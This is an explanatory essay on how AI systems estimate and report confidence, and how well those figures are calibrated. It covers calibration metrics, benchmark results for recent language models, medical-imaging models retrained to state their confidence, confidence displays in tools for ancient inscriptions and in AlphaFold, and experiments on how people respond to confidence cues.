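*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tests 27 methods of estimating a language model's confidence and sorts them by whether they use the probabilities of the words in the answer, the confidence the model states, or the agreement among repeated answers. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives a simple formula for each type.

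A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or a piece of a word, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To get one figure for an answer of m tokens, a developer can multiply their probabilities and take the m-th root:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 60%. The probability of that exact sequence is their product, 43%, but their geometric mean is 76%. *I-CALM* (2026) warns that confidence scores based on token probabilities depend on the rule for combining them, and that the length and wording of an answer can distort them. For example, a model that always names Canberra as the capital of Australia might start half its answers with "Canberra" and half with "The". Either first token would then have a probability of only 50%, although the model always names the same city.

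Commercial services often don't give users access to token probabilities, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*. A user can instead ask the model for the probability that its answer is correct. Researchers call the reply *verbalized confidence*. Asking works with any chatbot and adds almost nothing to the cost, but the number is itself generated text, and nothing guarantees that it matches how often the model is right.

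To measure agreement, a developer asks the model the same question several times and takes the share of replies that give the most common answer. If seven replies out of ten give the same invoice total, confidence is 70%. This takes ten times as much computing, and for longer answers the developer needs a way to decide whether differently worded replies agree. Agreement can be misleading, since a model that has learned a wrong date may repeat it in all ten replies.

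### Measuring how far off it is

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a tool gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 50 at 60% confidence, of which 60% are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so

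ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05

All of that error is in the answers that users are most likely to trust, so it matters more than its size suggests. An accountant who checks only answers with stated confidence below 87.5% would leave all 50 answers at 90% unchecked, even though their real accuracy is 80%, which is low enough to need checking.

The ECE also depends on how researchers choose the bins. If 70% of the answers at 60% confidence had been right, the tool would be underconfident in that bin and overconfident in the other, and its ECE would be 0.10. But if researchers put all 100 answers in a single bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, and the ECE would be zero.

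A tool can also have an ECE of zero and be useless for sorting cases, like the one that gave every patient a 50% chance of cancer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this happens whenever a model gives every answer the same confidence and that confidence equals its overall accuracy. If a tool reads 70 of every 100 invoices correctly and shows 70% for each, the accountant can't use the figure to decide which ones to check.

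Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, usually with the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for the tool that always shows 70%, 0.62 for the tool with an ECE of 0.05, and 1 for a tool whose correct answers all have higher confidence than its wrong ones.

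The *Brier score* reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. The tool that always shows 70% scores 0.21. The tool with an ECE of 0.05 scores 0.205, slightly better despite its worse calibration, because its two confidence levels give some information about which answers are right.

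### How recent models score

For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state a probability with every answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

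Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among the four options and stating 25% confidence every time. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, about the score of a model that always states 100% and is wrong 37% of the time. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's stated figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

Overconfidence depended heavily on the task. Most models did well on calculations, and their confidence was accurate. Flash-Lite was most overconfident on puzzles about moving objects and on questions requiring exact recall, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The benchmark also included questions meant to be unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The stronger models gave 25% confidence on these but were right much more often than that, so they were underconfident.

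Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models were not always better than older ones. GPT-5's Brier score (lower is better) improved from 0.141 at the low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at the high setting.

A good Brier score doesn't prove that a model is well calibrated, because the score also improves when a model gets more answers right. Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best score but was underconfident on all four types of question. The results also don't cover the very latest models. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, months before the benchmark appeared.

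Small models, which a hospital might run on its own computers, can be much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that when models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (their adjustable numbers) are simply asked to give their confidence as a percentage, they state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

### Which source does best

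Researchers have not found one source of confidence figures that is always best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes earlier studies with conflicting results. Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) found agreement among repeated answers better than stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows that the best source can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers are identical.

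Some evidence suggests that token probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, is substantially better at this.

A model may also contain better information about its accuracy than it reports. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity, but the models' stated confidence followed a different and almost unrelated signal. The researchers then adjusted the models' internal activity so that the stated confidence matched the accuracy signal, which substantially lowered calibration error in every model they tested. Users of a commercial chatbot can't do this because they don't have access to the model's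 internal workings.

### Correcting the figure

A developer with a record of past answers can also correct the figure without changing the model. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists three standard methods.

- **Histogram binning** replaces each figure with the accuracy that the developer observed in its bin. If answers at 90% were right 80% of the time, the tool now shows 80%.
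- **Temperature scaling** divides a model's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. For a yes-or-no answer, dividing by 2 turns odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1, so 90% becomes 75%.
- **Platt scaling** fits a multiplier and a shift, so it can also correct figures that are consistently too high or too low.

These corrections can greatly improve calibration but add no information about which answers are right.

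Making a model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones requires a different source of confidence or more training. In *Just how sure are you?* (2026), Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues retrained two small models, MedGemma and Qwen2-VL, that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. Before retraining, Qwen2-VL answered 59% of the questions in the easiest set correctly, but its average confidence was 98% when it was right and 95% when it was wrong.

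The researchers had each model answer every training question ten times and used the share of correct answers as the confidence it should state. They also repeated questions with a black image in place of the scan, or with different wrong options. The training rewarded a model for lowering its confidence by as much as these changes lowered its accuracy.

Across three sets of questions, retraining cut MedGemma's average ECE from 0.416 to 0.155 and raised its AUROC from 0.549 to 0.693. Qwen2-VL's ECE fell from 0.558 to 0.169, and its AUROC rose from 0.528 to 0.691. These are large gains in calibration, but at an AUROC of 0.69, a wrong answer still gets a higher confidence score than a correct one in about three comparisons out of ten.

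The study also shows why ECE alone is a poor way to choose a tool. On the easiest set, SteerConf, which combines MedGemma's replies to several prompts that steer its confidence, had a much better ECE than the retrained MedGemma (0.050 against 0.184). But the retrained model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, averaging 72% for right answers and 32% for wrong ones, compared with 71% and 58% for SteerConf. Much of the retrained model's calibration error came from underconfidence, since it was right 81% of the time with an average confidence of about 64%. A hospital could correct that with a method such as Platt scaling, but no such correction would make SteerConf as good at finding errors.

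### Showing only confident advice

Senoglu and colleagues also simulated a tool that shows clinicians the model's advice only when the model states a confidence of at least 6 out of 10. The simulation shows which advice would appear on the screen, but no clinicians took part, so it did not test what they would do with it.

On the easiest questions, which resembled those used in training, the retrained MedGemma gave advice in about 74 cases out of 100, and 71 of those answers were right. The retrained Qwen2-VL gave advice in about 47 cases, with 45 right. Its cut-off was stricter than it needed to be, since 66 of its answers in 100 were right overall and the cut-off hid about 21 of them.

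On the hardest questions, the original models gave high confidence for nearly every answer, so the cut-off screened out almost none of them. The clinician would have seen 76 wrong recommendations per 100 cases from MedGemma and 80 from Qwen2-VL. Retraining reduced these figures to 25 and 20.

This leaves a clinician with much less bad advice to catch, but only because the models gave less advice overall. Both retrained models had an AUROC close to 0.5 on these questions, so their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance. If the advice that passed the cut-off was about as accurate as the rest, more than three-quarters of it was still wrong. A doctor used to MedGemma's advice on the easiest cases, where 96% of the advice shown was right, could be badly misled.

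### When the cases change

A tool's calibration can fail on cases unlike those its developers used to measure or correct it. Senoglu and colleagues trained models on one set of questions and tested them on questions of that kind and two other kinds. For comparison, they also trained the models with ConfTuner, an earlier method. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for Qwen2-VL.

| Version of Qwen2-VL | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions | Unfamiliar and harder questions |
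|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.381 | 0.504 | 0.790 |
| Trained with ConfTuner | 0.068 | 0.229 | 0.360 |
| Trained by Senoglu and colleagues | 0.136 | 0.058 | 0.314 |

ConfTuner looked excellent on familiar questions, but its error was more than five times as large on the hardest set. The newer method did better on both unfamiliar sets, though its confidence figures were still far too high on the hardest one.

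Calibration error grows in this way when confidence stays the same while accuracy falls. A tool that always shows 70% has an ECE of zero when it is right 70% of the time and 0.46 when it is right 24% of the time. SteerConf came close to this pattern with MedGemma, with an ECE of 0.050 on the familiar questions, where it was right 70% of the time, and 0.487 on the hardest, where it was right 24% of the time.

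Correcting for a new clinic's base rate would not solve this problem, because the questions were different and the models were worse at answering them.

A hospital can instead check a sample of its own cases and recalibrate the tool on those, but a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 40 of 50 answers are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

The hospital would also need to repeat the check when the model changes. OpenAI's release notes record a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, a ChatGPT model, that reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". That may well be an improvement, but users would have had to relearn how seriously to take the model's caveats.

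### What developers ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks them to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does. They should be more explicit when they are less certain and when a mistake could do more harm. This fits the reasoning behind thresholds.

The document also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't specify how much worse each outcome is than the one before, so, unlike the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues, it doesn't determine how confident a model should be before it answers.

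By default, OpenAI wants its models to use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be" and to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. This makes conversation more natural, but an accountant can't compare "I think" with a threshold of 87.5%, and readers may interpret the phrase differently. The accountant can ask for a percentage to compare, but that figure is the model's stated confidence, with all the errors that *ConfidenceBench* measured. OpenAI revised the document containing this guidance in August 2026 and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

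In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models to have calibrated uncertainty, based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where that conflicts with the position of an official body. It also wants Claude to avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". These are separate requirements. A model that is internally 99% confident and reports 99% meets the second, but it fails the first if it is right only 60% of the time in such cases.

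Both companies test whether their models comply, but the published results show little about calibration. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Model Spec, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The test also averaged fewer than three prompts per part, so it gives little evidence about compliance with the uncertainty rule alone.

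Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 follows the constitution better than Sonnet 4.6 and hallucinates markedly less, but this doesn't show whether the model expresses less confidence in the false statements it still makes. *Constitutional Adherence*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration as one of several traits under honesty, so an honesty score wouldn't measure calibration separately either.

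Grading responses one at a time can't show whether an AI tool's stated confidence is accurate. A grader can see whether a response includes "I think", but has to collect many such responses and count the correct ones to learn whether answers with that phrase are right 60% or 95% of the time. *ConfidenceBench* does this for confidence stated as a percentage. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on every type of question, which suggests that this model fell short of Anthropic's standard by being too cautious.

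## Tools built to give experts evidence

A chatbot that states its confidence usually gives one number for a whole answer. Some specialist tools show experts much more, including rival answers and the places where a prediction is weakest. Well-documented examples include a pair of tools that help historians read damaged inscriptions and a system that predicts protein shapes. Outsiders have tested these tools, so there is some evidence of where their displays help and where they mislead.

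### Filling gaps in ancient inscriptions

Epigraphers, the historians who study inscriptions, often have to work out a damaged inscription's missing words, its place of origin and its date. They traditionally look for *parallels*, other inscriptions with similar wording or origins. *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) describes Ithaca, a neural network trained on 78,608 Greek inscriptions to help with all three tasks.

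A historian gives Ithaca the surviving text with a dash for each missing letter, and it returns 20 possible restorations ranked by probability. For a six-letter gap in an Athenian decree, it correctly ranked the Greek word for "alliance" first. Lower-ranked restorations included "assembly" and a word for a treaty between a state and a foreigner. All three fit the gap and are common in Athenian decrees, but a historian who sees that the text names both the Athenians and the Thessalians has a reason to prefer "alliance".

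Ithaca gives the probability that an inscription came from each of 84 ancient regions. Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues explain in *Predicting the past with Ithaca* (2022) that a map of these probabilities can show geographical connections. To date an inscription, Ithaca divides the years from 800 BC to AD 800 into 160 decades and gives a probability for each. It also highlights the words that most influenced a prediction. In one inscription about the Athenian expedition to Sicily, these were the name Nikias and the word for "generals". Ithaca dated the inscription to 413 BC, and historians had proposed 414–413 BC. A historian can judge whether a known commander's name is a good reason for that date.

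These probabilities depend partly on how Ithaca was trained, so they are not simple estimates of how often it is right. Its developers trained it to spread about 10% of its probability across options other than the correct one, partly to give historians a smoother range of hypotheses. The date distributions also depend on how precisely earlier scholars dated the training texts. If they had dated a text to 300–250 BC, the model learned to give each of those five decades 20%. A wide spread can therefore mean that the model has little evidence, or that scholars can rarely date such texts more precisely. The developers measured Ithaca's accuracy but not its calibration.

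Much of the same team later built Aeneas for Latin. According to Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025), it draws on more than 176,000 inscriptions and gives probabilities for an inscription's date and for which of 62 Roman provinces it came from. Its main addition is a ranked list of parallels, or similar inscriptions. Aeneas converts each inscription into numbers that represent its wording, date and origin, then finds the inscriptions with the most similar numbers. A historian can read each parallel and decide whether it supports a restoration.

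### A date with two peaks

The *Res Gestae Divi Augusti* is the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements, and historians disagree about when he wrote it. Aeneas produced a date distribution with a small peak around 10–1 BC and a larger one around AD 10–20, which match the two main hypotheses.

A single date would have hidden this dispute. Suppose a tool gave a 30% chance to 5 BC and a 70% chance to AD 15. If it showed only the most probable date, a historian wouldn't know that the earlier one was a serious possibility. If it showed the average, it would give about AD 9, which is outside both ranges. Assael and colleagues used this kind of average to measure Ithaca's dating accuracy, so a model doesn't score higher on their measure for showing two plausible periods.

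Alison Cooley, a historian and co-author of the Aeneas study, examined the result and says in the University of Warwick's *AI meets antiquity* that Aeneas used clues such as spelling and vocabulary, and that its two date ranges exactly reflected the division among scholars. In Science News's *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription*, Thea Sommerschield, who co-led the project, says this supports using Aeneas for such tasks. But Aeneas learned from dates that historians supplied, so it may partly be reproducing their disagreement. The two peaks represent the dispute well, but the height of the later one is weak evidence that the later date is right.

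A better test of Ithaca used a group of disputed Athenian decrees. Historians had conventionally dated these to before 446/5 BC, partly from the shape of one letter, but more recent work puts many of them in the 420s. Ithaca's developers removed the decrees from the training data, retrained the model and used it to date them. Its predictions averaged 421 BC and were on average 5 years from the newer dates, compared with 27 years for the dates in the original dataset. The training data didn't include the newer dates for these texts, so Ithaca couldn't have copied them, although it had still learned from other inscriptions that historians had dated.

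### What the evaluations measured

To test restoration, Assael and colleagues hid between one and ten letters of surviving text, so that they knew the right answer.

| Who restored the text | Exactly right | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Historians alone | 25% | 60% |
| Ithaca alone | 62% | 26% |
| Historians with Ithaca's 20 suggestions | 72% | 18% |

The historians and Ithaca did better together than either did alone, which researchers call *complementary performance*. The right answer was among Ithaca's 20 suggestions 78% of the time, so a person who always picked it out would score 78%. The historians closed more than half of the gap between that figure and the 62% Ithaca scored alone.

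However, the "historians" were two graduate students with seven years of training, who made about 50 restorations in two hours. They worked on only a sample of Ithaca's test texts. Assael and colleagues say they meant the experiment to measure the difficulty of the task and the potential for cooperation, not to compare historians directly with machines.

The Aeneas study was larger, with 23 historians and 60 inscriptions. Evans (2025), in *AI for the ancient world*, reports that the participants ranged from master's students to professors and worked under a time limit. They first did the tasks alone, then with either Aeneas's parallels or both its parallels and its predictions. ZME Science's *Google's DeepMind builds AI that helps archaeologists piece together Roman writings* reports that historians had a character error rate of 39% alone and 21% with the predictions, which was lower than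 the rate for Aeneas alone.

Historians using Aeneas also did best at identifying where a text came from, but on average they would have dated texts slightly more accurately by accepting the tool's answer. Whalen, writing for The Debrief, reports an average dating error of 31 years for historians alone, 14 for historians using Aeneas and 13 for Aeneas alone.

The historians found the parallels useful in 90% of cases, and their confidence rose by 44%, according to Nature Asia. A rise in confidence is good only if it is larger for correct answers than for wrong ones, and an average doesn't separate the two. Because the historians worked alone first, practice or a second look at the same problem may also explain some of their improvement.

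Neither study included a group who saw only the tool's top answer, so the results show that historians did better with help, but not whether seeing alternatives or parallels was the reason. Experiments on showing evidence to users can separate those effects. The studies also can't show how often historians would accept a wrong restoration over months of ordinary work, when they have no known correct text to check it against.

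Other researchers have checked how well the models do on their own. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland (2026), in *Stoicheia*, tested Ithaca and the Greek model released with Aeneas against a system they had built themselves. On 3,000 gaps from Ithaca's original test set, the older models' first choices were right 63% and 64% of the time, close to the published figure for Ithaca. On six recently edited inscriptions, which none of the models could have seen in training, their first choices were right 48% and 53% of the time. The two tests used different documents and scoring rules, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much performance falls on new texts. For the new inscriptions, nearly four in ten of each older model's lists of suggestions did not include the right answer.

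Accuracy also depends on gap length. In *Apollo Restore*, McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues (2026) present a newer model for Greek texts and point out that gaps of one to three letters make up about 69% of their test data. Experts can usually fill those gaps without help. On everyday papyri, Apollo Restore's top 20 suggestions included the right answer for 81% of gaps when the test covered only short gaps, but for 63% when every length from 1 to 20 letters counted equally.

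McGovern and colleagues also asked 20 experts to judge the model's restorations without knowing their source. When the model's first choice for an everyday papyrus differed from the published restoration, the experts rated it at least as good 37% of the time. These ratings measure plausibility, because nobody knows what the missing text said. In a timed test, the tool saved 1.3 minutes per text on average, but experts were faster with it on only 11 of 20 texts, about what chance would produce. The evidence that it speeds up experts is therefore weak.

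### Confidence in each part of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists call *residues* once they are part of the chain. Most proteins fold into shapes that affect what they do. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts these shapes, and a public database holds about 200 million of its predictions.

AlphaFold gives every residue a score from 0 to 100, called the predicted local distance difference test (pLDDT). The European Bioinformatics Institute's guide, *pLDDT*, explains that the score estimates how well the predicted structure around that residue would agree with an experimentally determined one. The comparison uses distances between nearby atoms. A pLDDT of 90 is therefore a predicted score for local accuracy, not a 90% chance that the residue is right.

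The guide describes what to expect at different scores but gives less advice about what to do. Two studies by structural biologists add to that advice: *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) and *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (Williams, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The table combines their advice with the guide's. The backbone is the protein's main chain, and side chains are the groups of atoms that branch off it.

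| pLDDT | Label | What to expect | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | Very high | Backbone and side chains are usually accurate | Use as a detailed hypothesis, and confirm important details by experiment |
| 70–90 | Confident | Backbone is usually right, but some side chains are misplaced | Use the general fold, and be wary of side chains |
| 50–70 | Low | A mixture of useful and misleading predictions | Leave out by default, or inspect the geometry before using |
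| Below 50 | Very low | Often no fixed shape, or too little information to predict one | Don't treat the drawn shape as a structure without other evidence |

A protein can have several compact parts, called *domains*, joined by flexible links. AlphaFold may predict the shape of each domain well but not the domains' positions relative to each other. A high pLDDT in every domain doesn't show that those positions are reliable, because the score covers only local structure.

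AlphaFold therefore has a separate measure, *predicted aligned error*, or PAE. EMBL-EBI's *PAE* defines it as the expected error in the position of one residue if the predicted and true structures were aligned on another residue. It is measured in ångströms (Å). An ångström is one ten-billionth of a metre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. The database shows PAE as a square grid with the protein's residues along both sides. Dark green marks pairs of residues whose relative position is probably accurate, and pale green marks pairs with a large expected error.

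In the guide's example, a picture of the predicted structure of mediator of DNA damage checkpoint protein 1 shows two domains close together. The PAE shows that their relative positions are essentially random, so a biologist who looked only at the picture might infer a contact that doesn't exist.

### Errors at very high confidence

Terwilliger and colleagues compared 102 AlphaFold predictions with electron density maps from X-ray experiments. They made the maps without using the proteins' published structures, so the maps weren't biased towards those structures. They also aligned predictions with the published structures and measured the distances between matching points on the backbone.

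| pLDDT | Median error | Share of residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

Errors grow as pLDDT falls, so the score helps users decide which parts to trust. But one residue in ten in the top band was still more than 2 Å out of place. For comparison, pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals differed by a median of 0.3 Å, and only 5% of residues differed by more than 2 Å.

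The errors in the table don't necessarily mean that pLDDT is overconfident, because they include gradual bending of the whole protein and misplaced domains, which pLDDT does not measure. When Terwilliger and colleagues adjusted for such distortions, the median difference for a whole predicted structure fell from 1.0 Å to 0.4 Å. Pairs of experimental structures also differed by 0.4 Å after the same adjustment. Much of the extra error was therefore in how parts of the protein fit together.

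Some of the error was local, though. The team placed AlphaFold's side chains on the experimental backbone to remove the effect of bending, then examined those with pLDDT of at least 70. About 7% were clearly incompatible with the experimental data, compared with 2% for the pairs of crystals. Residues that biologists had singled out in publications about these proteins were just as likely to be wrong. If a drug were designed to fit a pocket of ten residues, and each independently had a 7% chance of a wrong side chain, the chance of at least one error would be about 52%.

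About 86% of the residues in the sample had confidence scores above 90, compared with 36% in AlphaFold's predictions for all human proteins. The error rates for lower bands therefore rest on relatively few residues. The study also used AlphaFold2, which leaves out other molecules that can change a protein's shape, such as a drug bound to it.

A confident prediction can also be correct for a shape that the protein has only some of the time. The protein 4E-BP2 has no fixed structure on its own, but part of it folds into a helix when it binds to a partner. AlphaFold2 predicts the helix with high confidence, and EMBL-EBI notes that the bound structure was in AlphaFold2's training data. The prediction would help someone studying the bound protein but mislead someone studying it alone, and the confidence score doesn't indicate which state the prediction matches.

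### When low confidence is informative

A low pLDDT has two common explanations. AlphaFold may lack the information to predict a region's definite shape, or the region may be *disordered*, meaning it is naturally flexible and has no single shape. More data could improve the prediction in the first case, but no single structure would be correct for a disordered region. A low score is therefore often evidence about the protein itself.

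*Perspective on structure predictions of disorder*, a commentary on the study by Williams and colleagues, criticizes people for either treating low-confidence regions as realistic pictures of the protein or dismissing them as "spaghetti". The database's viewer can encourage the first mistake by drawing some of these regions as ribbons, the usual symbol for well-formed structure, even when they lack the chemical bonds that hold such structures together.

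Williams and colleagues sorted regions with pLDDT below 70 by checking how closely their atoms pack together and whether their geometry is physically reasonable. They found three main types:

- **Barbed wire** consists of wide loops with impossible geometry. The predicted positions are meaningless.
- **Pseudostructure** looks like parts of a folded protein but is poorly formed and isolated from the rest of the chain.
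- **Near-predictive** regions are packed like a real folded protein, and some are nearly correct despite their low scores.

One prediction, for part of a protein complex that helps cells start making proteins, had mostly low scores but closely matched an experimental structure. A user who discarded everything scoring below 70 would have lost it. But the evidence for such regions is still limited. Williams and colleagues found 551 predictions with a near-predictive stretch of at least 30 residues, and only 35 of them had an experimental structure covering a significant part of the low-scoring region.

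Moving the cut-off to 50 would remove most barbed wire but wouldn't solve the problem, because pseudostructure occurs at scores from 20 to 70. Users also have to examine the packing and geometry, and the team released a tool that does this automatically.

### Five design principles

**Tools should show alternatives.** An expert may know something that makes the second choice better than the first, or may recognise an answer they wouldn't have thought of. In one test by McGovern and colleagues, Apollo Restore ranked the published restoration of an Egyptian village's name second, after a longer form of the same name. Both experts who had the tool restored the name, while none of the three without it did. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates the benefit. A list should also come with an estimate of how often the right answer is missing, because 20 options can look exhaustive. Alternatives can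 also be lost when a text has several gaps. Apollo Restore inserts its first choice for one gap before filling the next, so an early mistake can affect everything after it.

Confidence scores are more useful when they show which parts of a prediction are uncertain. A protein with an average pLDDT of 80 might score 80 at every residue, or 95 at four-fifths of them and 20 at the rest. A biologist would have to be cautious about side chains everywhere in the first case, but could study most of the protein in detail and ignore one region in the second. Separate scores for each residue distinguish the two cases.

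**Tools should explain what a score measures.** PAE exists because a score for local shape doesn't measure how domains fit together. Similarly, Ithaca's probabilities for its restorations assume that the historian has counted the missing letters correctly. That assumption is often reasonable for Greek letters carved in a regular grid, but McGovern and colleagues note that a scribe writing on papyrus could squeeze ten letters into a space that looks big enough for four. Aeneas can restore gaps of unknown length, but its top 20 suggestions then include the right answer 58% of the time, down from 73% when the length is known.

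Tools should give users something they can check. A historian can look up a parallel and find that its context is different, which isn't possible with a bare probability. Evans says historians still need to check Aeneas's material against standard references and, where possible, images or the original objects. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland warn that a fluent restoration can gain "unearned authority" if scholars adopt it without an independent argument.

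Checking also requires knowing whether the tool and the expert rely on the same source. Ithaca's training texts include earlier editors' guesses. Assael and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because Ithaca offers suggestions for scholars to assess. But a historian who has read an editor's guess and then finds the same words in Ithaca's suggestions may count that guess twice. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland reduce this risk by releasing ten versions of their restoration model, each trained without a different tenth of the documents. A historian can choose a version that was not trained on the text in question, although its training data may include a paraphrase or commentary.

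AlphaFold's pLDDT confidence bands, like the tiers in hospitals' traffic-light alerts, are most useful when each is tied to a specific action. Some crystallography software removes residues with pLDDT below 70 by default. *AlphaFold two years on* describes software that instead converts pLDDT into an estimate of how uncertain each atom's position is, for use in the next stage of the analysis.

The right action still depends on the user's purpose. Paul Adams, who co-wrote the study by Terwilliger and colleagues, says in Berkeley Lab's *When is AI alone adequate for answering scientific questions?* that AlphaFold models are very useful for broad comparisons of how proteins evolved, but can't replace experimental data for designing drugs. Distantly related proteins may differ by 2–3 Å, so a typical error of 1.1 Å may not change the comparison. But the same error could make a drug appear to fit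 a pocket when it doesn't.

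## Experiments on whether people follow confidence cues

AlphaFold's confidence bands come with advice, but a biologist can ignore it, or follow it without making better decisions. Researchers test how people use signs of confidence by giving different groups the same kind of AI output with different cues beside it. They measure whether people respond to the cue and, separately, whether they make better decisions.

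### From graded alarms to confidence scores

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested *likelihood alarms*, which have several levels that show how likely a problem is. They reported that these alarms could help people divide their attention between tasks without adding to their mental load.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied pilots in a flight simulator who used a decision aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change during the flight had fewer ice-related stalls than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. They were also more likely to reverse an action that wasn't working. Pilots can feel how the aircraft is handling, so they had their own evidence to use when the aid's confidence dropped.

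In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that people responded to a model's stated confidence, but their decisions did not become more accurate. The researchers asked 72 online workers to judge whether people in US census records earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 records, participants gave their own answer, received information about a model's prediction, and then chose between their answer and the model's. Some also saw the model's confidence, expressed as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people.

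When the model's confidence was above 80%, participants who could see the confidence score switched to the model's answer much more often than those who couldn't. Between 50% and 80%, the two groups switched at similar rates. Participants who couldn't see the score switched at about the same rate whether the model's confidence was high or low. Showing the score had the effect its designers intended, but the final answers were no more accurate.

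A possible explanation, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that participants had usually already reached the same answer as the model when it was confident, so they had few answers to change. When the model wasn't confident, both it and the participants did badly. Participants scored 65% overall against the model's 75%, and were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence.

Mozannar and Sontag's deferral rule sends a case to a person only when that person is more likely than the model to be right, so a low confidence score gave these participants no reason to prefer their own answers. A low score improves a decision only if the person has a better option, such as checking a source or using a fact the model lacks.

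To give some participants useful information that the model lacked, Zhang and colleagues assigned half of them a model that ignored marital status, the most important item in the records, and told them so. This made no significant difference to how much people relied on the model. But leaving out marital status lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, so knowing it gave participants little advantage. The experiment was also small, with nine people for each combination of conditions.

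### Learning what a number means

Zhang and colleagues had checked that their model's confidence scores were accurate. Many tools' scores run too high or too low, and Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked whether people can learn from experience to correct for this.

Each of the 200 participants did 50 trials. On each trial, coloured dots moved on a screen for one second. The participant then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence figure rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately got feedback. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful information. The AI was right half the time, so calling every answer correct would score only 50%.

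Li and Steyvers randomly assigned people to four versions of the AI.

| How confidence related to correctness | Participants' accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: usually above 50% when right and below 50% when wrong | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident: the best dividing line was about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident: the best dividing line was about 25% | 62% | 88% |
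| Reversed: usually below 50% when right and above 50% when wrong | 42% | 69% |

People using the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end, when they still accepted 92% of its right answers. They had learned to treat 60% confidence as a sign that an answer was probably wrong and 90% as a sign that it was probably right, rather than simply becoming more suspicious of the AI.

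The reversed version was much harder. People began below chance because they took high confidence to mean that the AI was probably right. They later averaged 69%, but in the last 20 trials, 44% of this group failed to score above 60%, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

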